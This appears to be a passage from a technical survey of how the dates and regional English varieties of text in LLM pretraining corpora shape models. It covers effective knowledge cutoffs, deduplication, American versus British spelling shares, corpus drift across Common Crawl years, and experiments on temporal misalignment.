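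The method found the right date in the clearest cases. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J all trained on the Pile, which includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and all three matched that month sharply. On New York Times articles, where each month brings new articles instead of revised ones, perplexity for models trained on the Pile began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web text ends.

Models trained on more web text matched much older versions of Wikipedia articles. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its best match was mid-2019. LLaMA's included a copy from August 2022, but its best match fell between 2017 and 2020, the years of its web snapshots. FalconRW, trained on web pages collected up to February 2023, matched January 2020 best. Its developers had excluded every page from wikipedia.org, so it must have learned the articles from copies on other sites.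 Cheng and colleagues also tested three models with undisclosed training data. Llama 2 and Mistral again matched much earlier versions, while Gemma matched versions from about 2021.

### Why old versions dominate

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens of training text and searched it for copies of the same articles. They kept a search result if its text differed by less than 20% from at least one monthly version, and assigned it to the month of the closest version. In RedPajama, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Versions from around mid-2019 were the most common, and the model's perplexity was also lowest on versions from that time.

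One cause is that new snapshots contain old copies. A snapshot from 2023 includes Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016, probably because other websites copy articles and don't update them. The other cause is incomplete deduplication. FalconRW's corpus had two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. C4 had two copies of the article on Natalie Portman whose shared passage differed only in white space, although its developers had tried to remove repeated passages of three sentences. One part of RedPajama contained ten identical copies of the article on Adam Sandler.

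More thorough deduplication does not always help. The Pile's developers deliberately included their 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp match with March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, because removing the repeats gave more weight to older copies of Wikipedia text in the web pages. This is the study's best causal evidence, since it compares two versions of the same model that differ in deduplication. The evidence on RedPajama is a close correlation.

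Large corpora can repeat old pages because they combine many snapshots. FineWeb draws on 96 snapshots, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), and its developers removed duplicates only within each one. *TiC-LM* (2025) also removed duplicates only within each of its 114 snapshots, which run from May 2013 to July 2024, so that the data for earlier months would not depend on later months.

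An example shows how this makes the average date earlier. Suppose people write 100 new pages a year from 2019 to 2023, no page disappears, and a snapshot at the end of each year collects every existing page. A page from 2019 is then in all five snapshots, but a page from 2023 is in only one.

| Year of writing | Pages in the 2023 snapshot | Pages in all five snapshots combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100 | 500 |
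| 2020 | 100 | 400 |
| 2021 | 100 | 300 |
| 2022 | 100 | 200 |
| 2023 | 100 | 100 |
| Average year | 2021.0 | 2020.3 |

Pages in the 2023 snapshot are two years old on average, and pooling snapshots adds another eight months. Pooling also reduces the share of text from 2023 from 20% to under 7%. If the developer removes repeats across snapshots, each page counts once and the average date returns to 2021. The effect is weaker in practice because many pages disappear between snapshots.

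The example also suggests why a recent copy of Wikipedia can fail to update a model. Suppose the 100 pages from each year are that year's versions of the same 100 encyclopedia articles, copied onto other websites. The combined corpus then has 500 pages with the 2019 text and 100 with the 2023 text. Adding the encyclopedia's own 2023 edition raises the number of pages with the 2023 text to only 200. The developer would have to add that edition five times for the 2023 text to outnumber the 2019 text.

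### Effective cutoffs in newer models

The gap persists in newer open models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Wikipedia test on five base models whose training data runs to December 2023. The best matches were 37 to 63 months before that date, compared with a gap of 6 to 48 months for eight older models.

| Model | End of training data | Best-matching Wikipedia versions | Date implied by verb tense |
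|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | January 2029 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | April 2023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | April 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | April 2023 |

The last column comes from a different test, in which the model continues a phrase such as "In 2021 March there". For dates well in the past, the most likely next word is "was" or "were". The implied date is the first one for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more likely than "was" and "were". The results are within eight months of the end of the training data, except for OLMo 2 7B, whose estimate is far off. A simpler version of the test, with only a year in the phrase, gives 2024 for that model. Across 13 base models, the year-only test was wrong by about ten months on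 average, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia test.

These results can both be right, because the Wikipedia test identifies the versions most common in the training text, while the tense test depends on how writers refer to each year. A model could have learned that 2022 is in the past and still reproduce a 2019 version of an article. Later training text may also have more influence on tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the implied year for OLMo 2 1B moved from 2021 to 2023 after a second stage of pretraining on a smaller, curated collection.

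Tests with dated questions give still other dates. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find sudden drops in the quality of the answers. The last drop for Llama 3.3 70B was in September 2023, three months before its stated cutoff. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested the same model on monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. On the numerical questions that a model could not answer by repeating the previous month's value, its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Precise monthly figures probably appear in far fewer documents than major news does, so a model may need text from a longer period to learn them. For the Llama 3 models, the measured date ranges from 2019 to 2023 depending on the material.

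Training text from different sources can end at different times. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched OLMo 2's first-stage pretraining corpus and found that text from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee stopped in November 2022, 13 months before the cutoff stated in the base model's documentation.

Pęzik and colleagues also found several models whose scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff. They suggest that such partial cutoffs may correspond to different stages of training. One reason to doubt this is that 12 models from nine developers had their first drop in February 2023. Either the developers shared a source that had less material from that point, or the questions became harder. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, because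 Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer nearly half of the questions about the period between its two drops.

The newest commercial models' knowledge seems to end at about their stated cutoff or slightly later. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, asked 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month and looked for the first month in which accuracy had fallen to its final low level. That month matched the stated cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash (March 2026) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (June 2026). It was June 2026 for both GPT-6 Astra, which has a stated cutoff of 30 April, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a stated cutoff of 16 February, although the estimate for Sol could be up to three months too late. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warned that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

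These models may still be less accurate about recent months than about earlier ones. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached its low point. The models could also have a gap of several years on the Wikipedia test, which measures something else. That test requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, so it works only on open models, as Pęzik and colleagues note. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether old versions of documents still dominate what the leading commercial models have learned.

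## Comparisons of word use across countries and years

Researchers can compare word use without addresses or dates, even in corpora such as the Pile. Differences are easy to find this way but harder to explain, because word use also varies with the topic and the kind of page.

### Measuring a difference

Take two corpora of a million words each. Corpus A has "color" 300 times and "colour" 100 times. Corpus B has "color" 80 times and "colour" 320 times. The simplest measure is the American form's share of the pair:

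share = f(color) / (f(color) + f(colour))

Here f is a word's frequency. The share is 75% in A and 20% in B.

The log frequency ratio compares the same word in two corpora:

LR(word) = log₂(f_A(word) / f_B(word))

A value of 1 means the word is twice as frequent in A, and −1 means it is twice as frequent in B. "Color" has a ratio of 1.9 and "colour" a ratio of −1.7. This measure works even for words that have no exact counterpart, such as "fortnight", but it is sensitive to topic. If B had twice as much text about paint, it might have "color" 160 times and "colour" 640 times. The share of "color" would still be 20%, but the ratios would change to 0.9 and −2.7. Subtracting one ratio from the other removes the effect of topic, since the difference is 3.6 in both cases.

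To compare whole vocabularies, researchers can use a divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite if one corpus contains a word that the other lacks, as almost any two real corpora do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q) / 2

The divergence ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for corpora with no words in common. If the vocabulary contained only "color" and "colour", the divergence between A and B would be 0.23 bits. But the two spellings make up only 400 of every million words, so they add less than 0.0001 bits to the divergence of the full vocabularies. A large total is therefore more likely to come from differences in topic or genre than from spelling.

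Dunn measured overall similarity in word use with the Spearman correlation, which compares how two sets of text rank words by frequency. English web text from different countries correlated at 0.758 on average, but web text and tweets from the same country correlated at only 0.634. The kind of text evidently affected word use more than the country did. Comparing countries can therefore mislead if one country's pages are mostly from blogs and the other's are mostly from shops.

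All of these measures also vary by chance, and they vary more than they would if words occurred independently, because the same word tends to recur within a document. One long article about paint might contain "colour" fifty times. Resampling whole documents instead of single words gives a realistic margin of error.

### American and British forms in six corpora

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*. They compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms from reference works and websites. Of these, 1,538 are spelling pairs, such as "center" and "centre", and 275 are vocabulary pairs, such as "flashlight" and "torch". They counted both forms in six pretraining corpora and calculated the American share of each pair. They then combined the shares for each corpus, apparently weighting rare and common pairs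 equally. The last column of the table shows the results of DiAlign, their method for classifying whole documents.

| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary | American share, DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (unpublished novels) | 86.81% | 75.00% | 79.90% |
| Wikipedia | 72.94% | 61.43% | 72.18% |
| C4 | 75.12% | 67.00% | 73.67% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 77.34% | 68.35% | 74.04% |
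| RedPajama (sample) | 76.03% | 66.05% | 72.38% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.30% | 67.77% | 75.13% |

All six corpora favor American forms on every measure. C4's share of American spellings is well above 51.3%, the share of its pages that Dodge and colleagues traced to American servers. Both figures can be right, because many people outside the United States use American forms, including most writers in the Philippines and, for some words, in Canada. The share of American forms is more relevant to what a model learns about spelling, but it is a poor estimate of how much of the text Americans wrote.

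Nayeem and Rafiei also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each corpus. This test ranks the pairs by the size of the difference between the two frequencies and checks whether the larger differences mostly favour one side. All six corpora differed significantly from an even split (p < 0.01). This result is weak evidence about the size of the skew, because with so many pairs even a slight lean would be significant. The pairs are also not independent, because a writer who prefers "organize" will usually write "realize" too.

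The method of averaging matters more. Nayeem and Rafiei applied the same list to Anthropic's public collection of preference judgments and reported both kinds of average. American forms made up 78.87% of all occurrences, but the average over pairs was 93.85% for spelling and 80.91% for vocabulary. The more frequent pairs must have leaned less towards American English than the rare ones. If the same is true of C4, its American share would also be lower when every occurrence counts equally.

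Some of the pairs do not separate the two countries cleanly. Oxford University Press, a British publisher, uses "organize", so some British text counts as American. Pairs ending in -ize and -ise make up 11.58% of the list, or about 14% of the spelling pairs. Even if C4 used only the -ize form in all of them, the other spelling pairs would still average 71% American, assuming equal weights. Some American text also counts as British, because Americans often write "dialogue" and "catalogue", which are listed as British spellings. Nayeem and Rafiei found that this group of pairs was comparatively balanced.

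Vocabulary pairs are less reliable, because many of the words have other meanings. The list counts "flat" and "lift" as British, even when an American is writing about a flat surface or lifting a box. In one dataset, Nayeem and Rafiei removed the pair "mail" and "post" because "post" so often meant an online post. Such words could explain part of the gap between C4's 67.00% for vocabulary and 75.12% for spelling. The boundary between vocabulary and spelling pairs is also unclear. The study reports 275 vocabulary pairs in one place, which is 15% of the list, but gives their share as 21% in another.

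### The DiAlign score

Nayeem and Rafiei designed DiAlign to capture differences such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend", which a list of single words cannot. The program takes every run of two to five consecutive words in a document, which gives 4N − 10 spans for N words (190 for 50 words). It discards spans that contain the name of a person, organisation or place, and spans made up entirely of very common words, such as "of the".

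DiAlign then looks up each remaining span in the American and British collections of Google Books, averaging its yearly frequency from 1950 to 2022. It drops any span that is missing from either collection. For the others it calculates the log frequency ratio and a weight:

LR = log₂(f_Am / f_Br)

w = |f_Am − f_Br| / (f_Am + f_Br)

The weight is close to 0 for a span that is about equally common in both collections and close to 1 for one that is much more common in one of them. DiAlign multiplies it by 1.5 if the span contains a word from the list of pairs. Finally, it adds up LR × w for the spans that favour American English (S_Am), does the same for those that favour British English while ignoring the minus sign (S_Br), and normalises:

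P_Am = S_Am / (S_Am + S_Br)

A document counts as American if P_Am is above one half.

Suppose only two spans in a sentence favour either side. "The color of" is four times as common in American books, so its ratio is 2. The 1.5 multiplier raises its weight from 0.6 to 0.9, so it contributes 1.8. "At the weekend" is eight times as common in British books, so its ratio is −3. Its weight is 0.78, so it contributes 2.3. P_Am is then 1.8 / 4.1, or 0.44, and the sentence counts as British. A span only 10% more common on one side would contribute less than 0.01.

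Because the spans overlap, a word in the middle of a text belongs to 14 of them, so a single "colour" can have a large influence in a short passage. DiAlign also discards some of the best evidence, such as phrases that appear only in American books, because they have no British frequency.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested the method on 1,500 short news passages, half from the US news section of HuffPost and half from the BBC's coverage of England. It classified 93.18% of them correctly, and 92.91% when it used only books from 2000 to 2022. Accuracy was still 91.31% without the weights and the 1.5 multiplier, so most of the method's success comes from the basic frequency ratios.

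However, the reported precision and recall imply that the errors were uneven, with DiAlign correctly classifying about 96% of the passages from one outlet and 90% of those from the other. At the same error rates, C4's measured American share of 73.67% would correspond to a true share of about 74% if British passages were harder to classify, or about 81% if American passages were.

It is doubtful that the error rates carry over, because the two outlets differ in more than their variety of English. One covers American national news, while the other covers news from England, with its own courts, councils and police forces. Removing names does not remove phrases such as "the county council". The HuffPost passages are also longer, averaging 34.4 words against 24.7. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge the differences in topic and style, and suggest testing on texts with matched subjects and independently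 assigned labels. Without such a test, the 93.18% figure shows only how well DiAlign separates these two outlets, and its accuracy on ordinary web pages could be considerably lower.

The DiAlign results for the six corpora, each based on 10,000 documents, agree well with the counts of spelling pairs. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because DiAlign's spans contain the same spellings and give them extra weight. The method also has no category for other varieties of English, so it must classify a page from Lagos or Delhi as American or British, or find no evidence.

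### Text labelled by country

Nayeem and Rafiei use British English as the reference partly because British rule left British English conventions in the schools, courts and newspapers of countries such as India and Nigeria. Corpora with country labels can be used to check how well two varieties represent the others. *Expanding horizons in the study of World Englishes* (Davies and Fuchs, 2015) describes GloWbE, a corpus of 1.9 billion words from 1.8 million web pages in 20 countries. Its builders searched Google for very common three-word phrases such as "but if it", one country at a time, and downloaded the results. About 60% of the text comes from blogs.

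Google assigned the pages in GloWbE to countries. For a .com address, it used the server's location, the sites that linked to the page's site and the places its visitors came from. Davies and Fuchs report that they checked hundreds of sites and found none in the wrong country. This method is probably better than using the server or the domain ending alone, but it locates the website, not the person who wrote the page. The sizes of the national sections reflect the builders' choices, so GloWbE can be used to study how people in a country write, but not how much of the web they wrote. The United States and Britain have about 387 million words each, India 96 million and Nigeria 43 million.

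Canadian English mixes American and British forms. Writers in Canada and the United States chose "dove" over "dived" in about 77% of cases, compared with 18% in Britain. Writers in the two North American countries also prefer "gotten", "proven" and "different than", but Canadians usually write "colour" and "centre". If half the forms in a corpus are American, the corpus could contain an even mix of American and British pages, or Canadian pages that use both sets of forms.

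The comparison of "dove" and "dived" also shows why such work needs so much text. The two words appeared after a pronoun only 1,124 times in the whole corpus, about once every 1.7 million words. The International Corpus of English, which linguists had widely used for such comparisons, has only about a million words for each country.

GloWbE also shows differences beyond those between American and British English. "Hand phone" is common in Malaysia, and "Eve teasing", meaning public sexual harassment, is used mainly in South Asia. Writers in several countries where English is mostly a second language use "equipments" and "discuss about", which are rare in Britain and the United States. Comparing only American and British word pairs would miss all of these, so a corpus could contain "color" and "colour" equally often and still include almost no Nigerian or Indian English.

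English grammar also differs between countries. In *Modeling Global Syntactic Variation in English Using Dialect Classification*, Dunn (2019) trained a classifier to identify 14 national varieties, using web pages labelled by domain ending and tweets labelled by where they were posted. An algorithm first learned a set of grammatical patterns from separate text. One pattern is a noun followed by a verb of transfer, a living recipient and another noun, as in "he mailed Mary a letter" and "she gave me a hand". The classifier then used how often each pattern appeared in samples of 1,000 words.

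Dunn measured success with the F1 score, an average of two rates: the share of samples assigned to a country that really came from it, and the share of samples from that country that the classifier found. Using the grammatical patterns, the classifier scored 0.96 on web text and 0.92 on tweets, out of a maximum of 1. Its errors also made sense, since it confused American and Canadian web samples 221 times but Canadian and British ones only 36 times.

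Single words scored even higher, at 1.00 on both kinds of text and again in all seven languages of a later study. Dunn attributes part of their success in that study to place names and local subjects. A sample that mentions Christchurch probably comes from New Zealand, but the mention is not evidence of how New Zealanders use English. The same problem affects any comparison of full vocabularies between countries. Local subjects still matter to a model's users, because a corpus with few Nigerian place names probably also has few facts about Nigeria.

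The grammatical differences were less stable than the high scores suggest. The classifier's score fell to 0.33 when Dunn trained it on web pages and tested it on tweets, and to 0.40 in the reverse direction. The classifier trained on web pages found only 1% of the tweets from England, and only 20% of the tweets it labelled American were from the United States. Scores for single words also fell, to 0.49 and 0.55. The classifier had evidently learned differences between countries' web pages, including differences in the kinds of pages, and many of these did not apply to tweets.

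The grammar itself had a geographic skew. Samples from England contained its patterns 14% more often than average, while those from Pakistan and the Philippines contained them 17% less often. Dunn thinks this is probably because the algorithm learned mostly from text from countries such as Britain, so it missed constructions that are common elsewhere. The varieties the grammar covered least well were still among the easiest to identify, because they differed most from the rest.

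### Drift between snapshot years

Thomas and colleagues studied change over time in three corpora made from Common Crawl snapshots: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). They left out the machine-written and translated parts of Nemotron-CC and grouped the remaining pages by snapshot year.

The median document became longer in all three corpora. The text also became easier to compress, and GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, handled it more efficiently. These trends may be related, since longer documents usually contain more repetition, which makes them easier to compress.

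Thomas and colleagues also compared each year with the first, 2013, on the mix of parts of speech, the frequency of each token, and the mix of topics, which a classifier from the OLMo 3 project assigned. The distance from 2013 grew almost every year on all three measures.

They used embeddings to track changes in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They averaged the embeddings of each year's documents and measured how far each average was from the 2013 average. The distance grew steadily with three different embedding models.

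To put the movement of a corpus's average in context, Thomas and colleagues also measured the distances between corpora. Over the whole period, the drift within a single corpus was about as large as the distance between DCLM and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and about half the distance between FineWeb and DCLM. The choice of years can therefore change a corpus's contents as much as the choice between some filtering pipelines. The documents had mostly shifted together instead of spreading out. With two of the embedding models, the typical distance from a document to its tenth-nearest neighbour changed by less than a tenth as much as the average moved.

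The three corpora went through different filters, so their agreement makes it unlikely that one developer's filter caused the drift. The average quality scores in FineWeb and DCLM also stayed nearly constant over the years. But all three corpora come from the same crawl, so a change in the crawler would affect them all. The measures also overlap. If the crawler collected more recipes and fewer news stories, the topics, parts of speech, token frequencies and embeddings would all change, even if everyone kept writing as before.

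### Old pages and new hosts

A snapshot's year is the year its pages were collected, not necessarily the year they were written, so Dunn did not divide the 423-billion-word Corpus of Global Language Use, which is built from web pages, by date. Deleting repeated text can remove some old pages, but it cannot show when the pages were written.

Old pages in a snapshot make a change in the language look smaller and slower than it is. Suppose that people used a word 10 times per million words until this year, when its frequency in new writing doubled to 20. If new writing makes up a fifth of this year's snapshot, the word appears 12 times per million in the whole snapshot. The measured increase from last year's snapshot would be 20% instead of 100%, and the base-2 log frequency ratio would be 0.26 instead of 1.

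Changes in the crawl can have the opposite effect and make it look as if the language has changed when it hasn't. The clearest case is 2017, when the mix of topics in all three corpora changed more sharply than in any other year while the crawler was reaching many more sites. According to Common Crawl's *January 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017), that month's crawl added every accessible page within two links of the million most popular domains, as ranked by the web-traffic company Alexa. It also kept using donated lists of domain names with European country endings such as .fr, .de and .pl. In March, Common Crawl added 600 million addresses close to the home pages of the 8 million most central hosts. Common Crawl says the following crawl added another 390 million from around the top 16 million.

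By Dunn's count, the number of pages rose from 16.9 billion in 2016 to 37.3 billion in 2017, partly because there were twelve crawls instead of nine. The average crawl also grew by about two thirds. Most of the jump in topics probably comes from the new sites, not from a sudden change in what people wrote about.

The wider crawl also makes it harder to separate changes over time from differences between places. More European sites can bring in more English by second-language writers, many of whom learned British spelling. If the American share of spellings fell between the 2016 and 2018 snapshots, these extra sites could be the cause, rather than a change in how people spell. Comparing only hosts that appear in both years would remove much of this effect, but it would favour long-lived sites and still not show when the text on them was written.

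### Machine-written text after 2022

Some of the recent drift may come from text written by language models. Thomas and colleagues used a program to estimate the probability that a machine wrote each text, and averaged the estimates for each snapshot year of FineWeb and Nemotron-CC. The average was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, then rose sharply. DCLM ends too early to show the change.

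They also found that four expressions associated with chatbots became more frequent over the same period: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note" and "rich tapestry". Neither method can establish how much of the text is machine-written, because detectors make mistakes, people can pick up words that chatbots use often, and an article about chatbots may quote "as a large language model". But the detector's errors did not produce a rising trend before 2022, so the timing of the increase is good evidence that machine-written text has entered the snapshots.

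Machine-written text probably makes up a larger share of new pages than of a snapshot as a whole. Only about a third of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 release had new addresses. If 5% of the text in such a snapshot were machine-written and all of it appeared on those pages, it would make up about 15% of their text. But machine-written text cannot explain most of the drift since 2013, because the other trends began long before 2022.

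Adding model-written text also doesn't necessarily make a corpus more American. Nayeem and Rafiei tested ten models with no country specified, and DiAlign classified between 66% and 79% of each model's answers as American, about the same range as for the six corpora. If answers from a model at the top of that range replaced a tenth of C4, the share of C4 classified as American would rise by only about half a percentage point.

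## Training experiments that vary the date of the text

Training experiments can show how a model would have behaved if trained on newer text, which an audit cannot. They keep the model design and the amount of text the same and change only the years the text comes from. If the models then differ by more than the chance variation between training runs, the choice of years must be the cause. Comparing two released models of different ages doesn't isolate this effect, because the newer one usually also has more parameters, more training text and a different quality filter.

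Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 and 2022 differ in which sites the crawler reached, as well as in the age of the text. The experiments therefore give strong evidence about the effect of choosing one set of snapshots over another, but weaker evidence about the effect of changes in language and the world.

### Predicting later news

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained pairs of 287-million-parameter models. One model in each pair was trained only on documents published up to September 2017, and the other, the control, on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both models predicted 24,000 other documents from 2018 and 2019.

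| Source | Perplexity, outdated model | Perplexity, control | Increase | Share of control's training documents from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public news collection | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 23.07 | 21.38 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The outdated model did worse than the control on all three sources, and the gap grew over the two test years. Its size can't be used to compare how quickly the sources age, because it was largest where the control's training data had the most text from the test period. Recent text made a difference even in the public news collection, where only about one in 16 of the control's training documents came from that period.

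The outdated model's predictions got worse fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. They were also poor for 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok" and "Ardern". The model's perplexity on these words was 110, compared with 22 for all words. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article, but fell to 76 at the second appearance if the first was still within the model's context. The model could then copy the word, even though it had hardly appeared in the training data.

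Lazaridou and colleagues found the same contrast in question answering, where old training text did the most harm when a model had to answer from memory. They trained models on news up to different years and asked each who held certain government offices in 2019. Models whose training text ended earlier were substantially less accurate. But when they supplied a 2009 news article along with a question about it, models trained to the end of 2008 and to the end of 2009 scored exactly the same.

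### Temporal degradation

To compare tasks that age at different speeds, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, defined temporal degradation, the performance a model loses for each year of mismatch between its training and test data. Let S(s, t) be the score on test data from year t after training on data from year s. For each training year, they calculate

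D(s, t) = (S(t, t) − S(s, t)) × sign(s − t)

The bracket is the number of points lost by training on a year other than the test year. The sign is −1 if the training year is earlier than the test year and +1 if it is later, so losses in both directions lie along one rising line. The slope of the best-fitting line is the degradation for test year t, and the average of these slopes over all test years is the degradation for the task.

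Suppose a model scores 90 on 2016 data after training on 2016 data, 86 after training on 2014 data and 88 after training on 2018 data. The values of D are 0, −4 and 2, and the best-fitting line rises by 1.5 points per year. The score falls by 2 points for each year the training data is older than the test data and by 1 point for each year it is newer, but temporal degradation combines the two directions into one number.

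Luu and colleagues applied the measure to fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on labelled examples of a single task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks with data from different periods, repeating each run five times. Scores fell by 7.7 points per year for identifying a politician's party from a tweet, 5.5 for identifying which of three publishers had produced an article, and only 0.3 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review.

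Some of the loss on the party task came from a shift in the share of tweets from each party. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier trained on the earlier tweets would label too many of the later ones Republican even if politicians had kept writing in the same way.

All of these models also started from the same pretrained GPT-2, so the figures show how much the age of the labelled examples matters, not the age of the web text, but further pretraining on text from the test period helped only a little.

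### Four versions of C4

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) rebuilt C4 with Common Crawl data up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. For five of the tasks that Luu and colleagues had used, they fine-tuned each model separately on labelled data from each period, then tested every resulting model on every available test year.

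The comparison includes only models with the same fine-tuning year and the same test year, to isolate the effect of pretraining. The table shows the points lost per year of mismatch. Its last column is for a much smaller model of 20 million parameters that went through the same procedure.

| Task | Fine-tuning, 1.5 billion | Pretraining, 1.5 billion | Pretraining, 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article | 5.63 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
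| News summaries | 2.91 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| Party of a politician from a tweet | 4.93 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Conference that published an AI paper | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Mean | 2.84 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The larger model lost about seven times as many points from outdated labelled examples as from outdated pretraining text. The pretraining effect still appeared on all five tasks, and the correlation between years of mismatch and points lost averaged 0.61.

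Fine-tuning on data from the test year did not remove the effect of the pretraining date. When all four models were fine-tuned and tested on 2016 articles in the publisher task, the one pretrained on the 2016 version of C4 got 89.6% right, compared with 87.6% for the 2013 version, 84.8% for 2019 and 86.1% for 2022. When the fine-tuning articles came from 2010 instead, all four scored between 52% and 53%.

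The 2019 version did worse than the 2022 version on that test, although it was closer in date, which suggests a fair amount of noise. Longpre and colleagues pretrained each version only once. They report a statistically significant effect on every task, but the many comparisons behind that result reuse the same four pretrained models, so one model that happened to turn out badly would affect the results on all five tasks.

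A general decline in the quality of web text could also produce part of the pattern. The news tests end in 2016, so the mismatched model is the newer one in most of their comparisons, and a quality classifier gave the later versions of C4 lower scores. If later text made worse models regardless of the test's date, performance on these tests would still fall as the mismatch grew.

The tweets provide a better check because they run to 2021. After fine-tuning on tweets from 2020 and 2021, the model pretrained on the 2013 version scored 53.6% on tweets from 2012, and the one pretrained on the 2019 version scored 48.4%. On tweets from 2021, the 2019 version scored higher, at 93.7% compared with 91.9% for the 2013 version. A difference in overall quality would favour the same model both times, so the match between pretraining and test dates must account for at least some of the effect.

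If performance kept falling by 0.41 points per year of mismatch, a ten-year mismatch would lower it by about 4 points. That is modest, but all five tasks came with labelled examples for fine-tuning. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax rules supplies no such examples, so the age of the pretraining text may matter more in that case. Longpre and colleagues did not test models without fine-tuning, though they suspect the results would be similar.

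### A model for every year

Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a model for every snapshot year of FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, the three web corpora whose drift they had measured. Each model had 411 million parameters and trained on 8.2 billion tokens. The researchers did not fine-tune the models, and tested how well each one predicted web text from every year of its corpus.

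They reported excess loss, with the model trained on the test year's own text as the baseline:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the loss of the model trained on text from year s when tested on text from year t. An invented example shows why the subtraction matters.

| Invented losses | Tested on 2015 text | Tested on 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 2015 text | 3.00 | 3.30 |
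| Model trained on 2023 text | 3.05 | 3.10 |

The 2015 model's loss is 0.30 higher on the 2023 text than on the 2015 text. Part of that gap arises because the 2023 text is harder to predict, and even the model trained on it has a loss of 3.10. The 2015 model's excess loss on the 2023 text is therefore 3.30 − 3.10 = 0.20. Raw losses are even more misleading for the 2023 model, which has a lower loss on the 2015 text than on text from its own year. Its excess loss on the 2015 text is 3.05 − 3.00 = 0.05, so the mismatch raises its loss too.

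A full table of this kind has a row for each training year and a column for each test year. Excess loss is zero on the diagonal, where the two years are the same. Thomas and colleagues found that it grew smoothly with the distance between the years in all three corpora, even though their developers had used different filters. With only one training run per model, any single cell could be off by chance, but chance would not produce the same smooth pattern three times.

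Models trained on old text and tested on new text also had a larger excess loss than models trained on new text and tested on old text. Longpre and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry in their task scores, but for gaps of more than three years, their only results for old models tested on new data came from tweets and scientific papers.

Standard benchmarks can miss this kind of ageing almost entirely. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens each, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They used FineWeb-Edu's snapshot dates and built separate instruction data for each year to keep later information out of post-training. Each model's perplexity changed direction at its cutoff, as expected if its knowledge ended there. Yet the models' average scores on seven common tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following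 varied only between 39.4 and 41.8.

### Why old models lose more

New words and events are one reason for the asymmetry. Suppose a new word makes up one in 10,000 words of this year's text, while last year's model gives it a probability of one in 10 million. This word alone adds about 0.00085 bits per word to the old model's loss on new text, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence formula. In the opposite case, the new model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to a word that hardly occurs in last year's text, which adds only about 0.00014 bits per word, a sixth as much.

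A word that went out of use would have the reverse effect and make old text harder for the new model to predict. But old pages persist in new snapshots, so the training data of a recent model still includes plenty of older vocabulary, while a 2015 snapshot contains no text from 2023.

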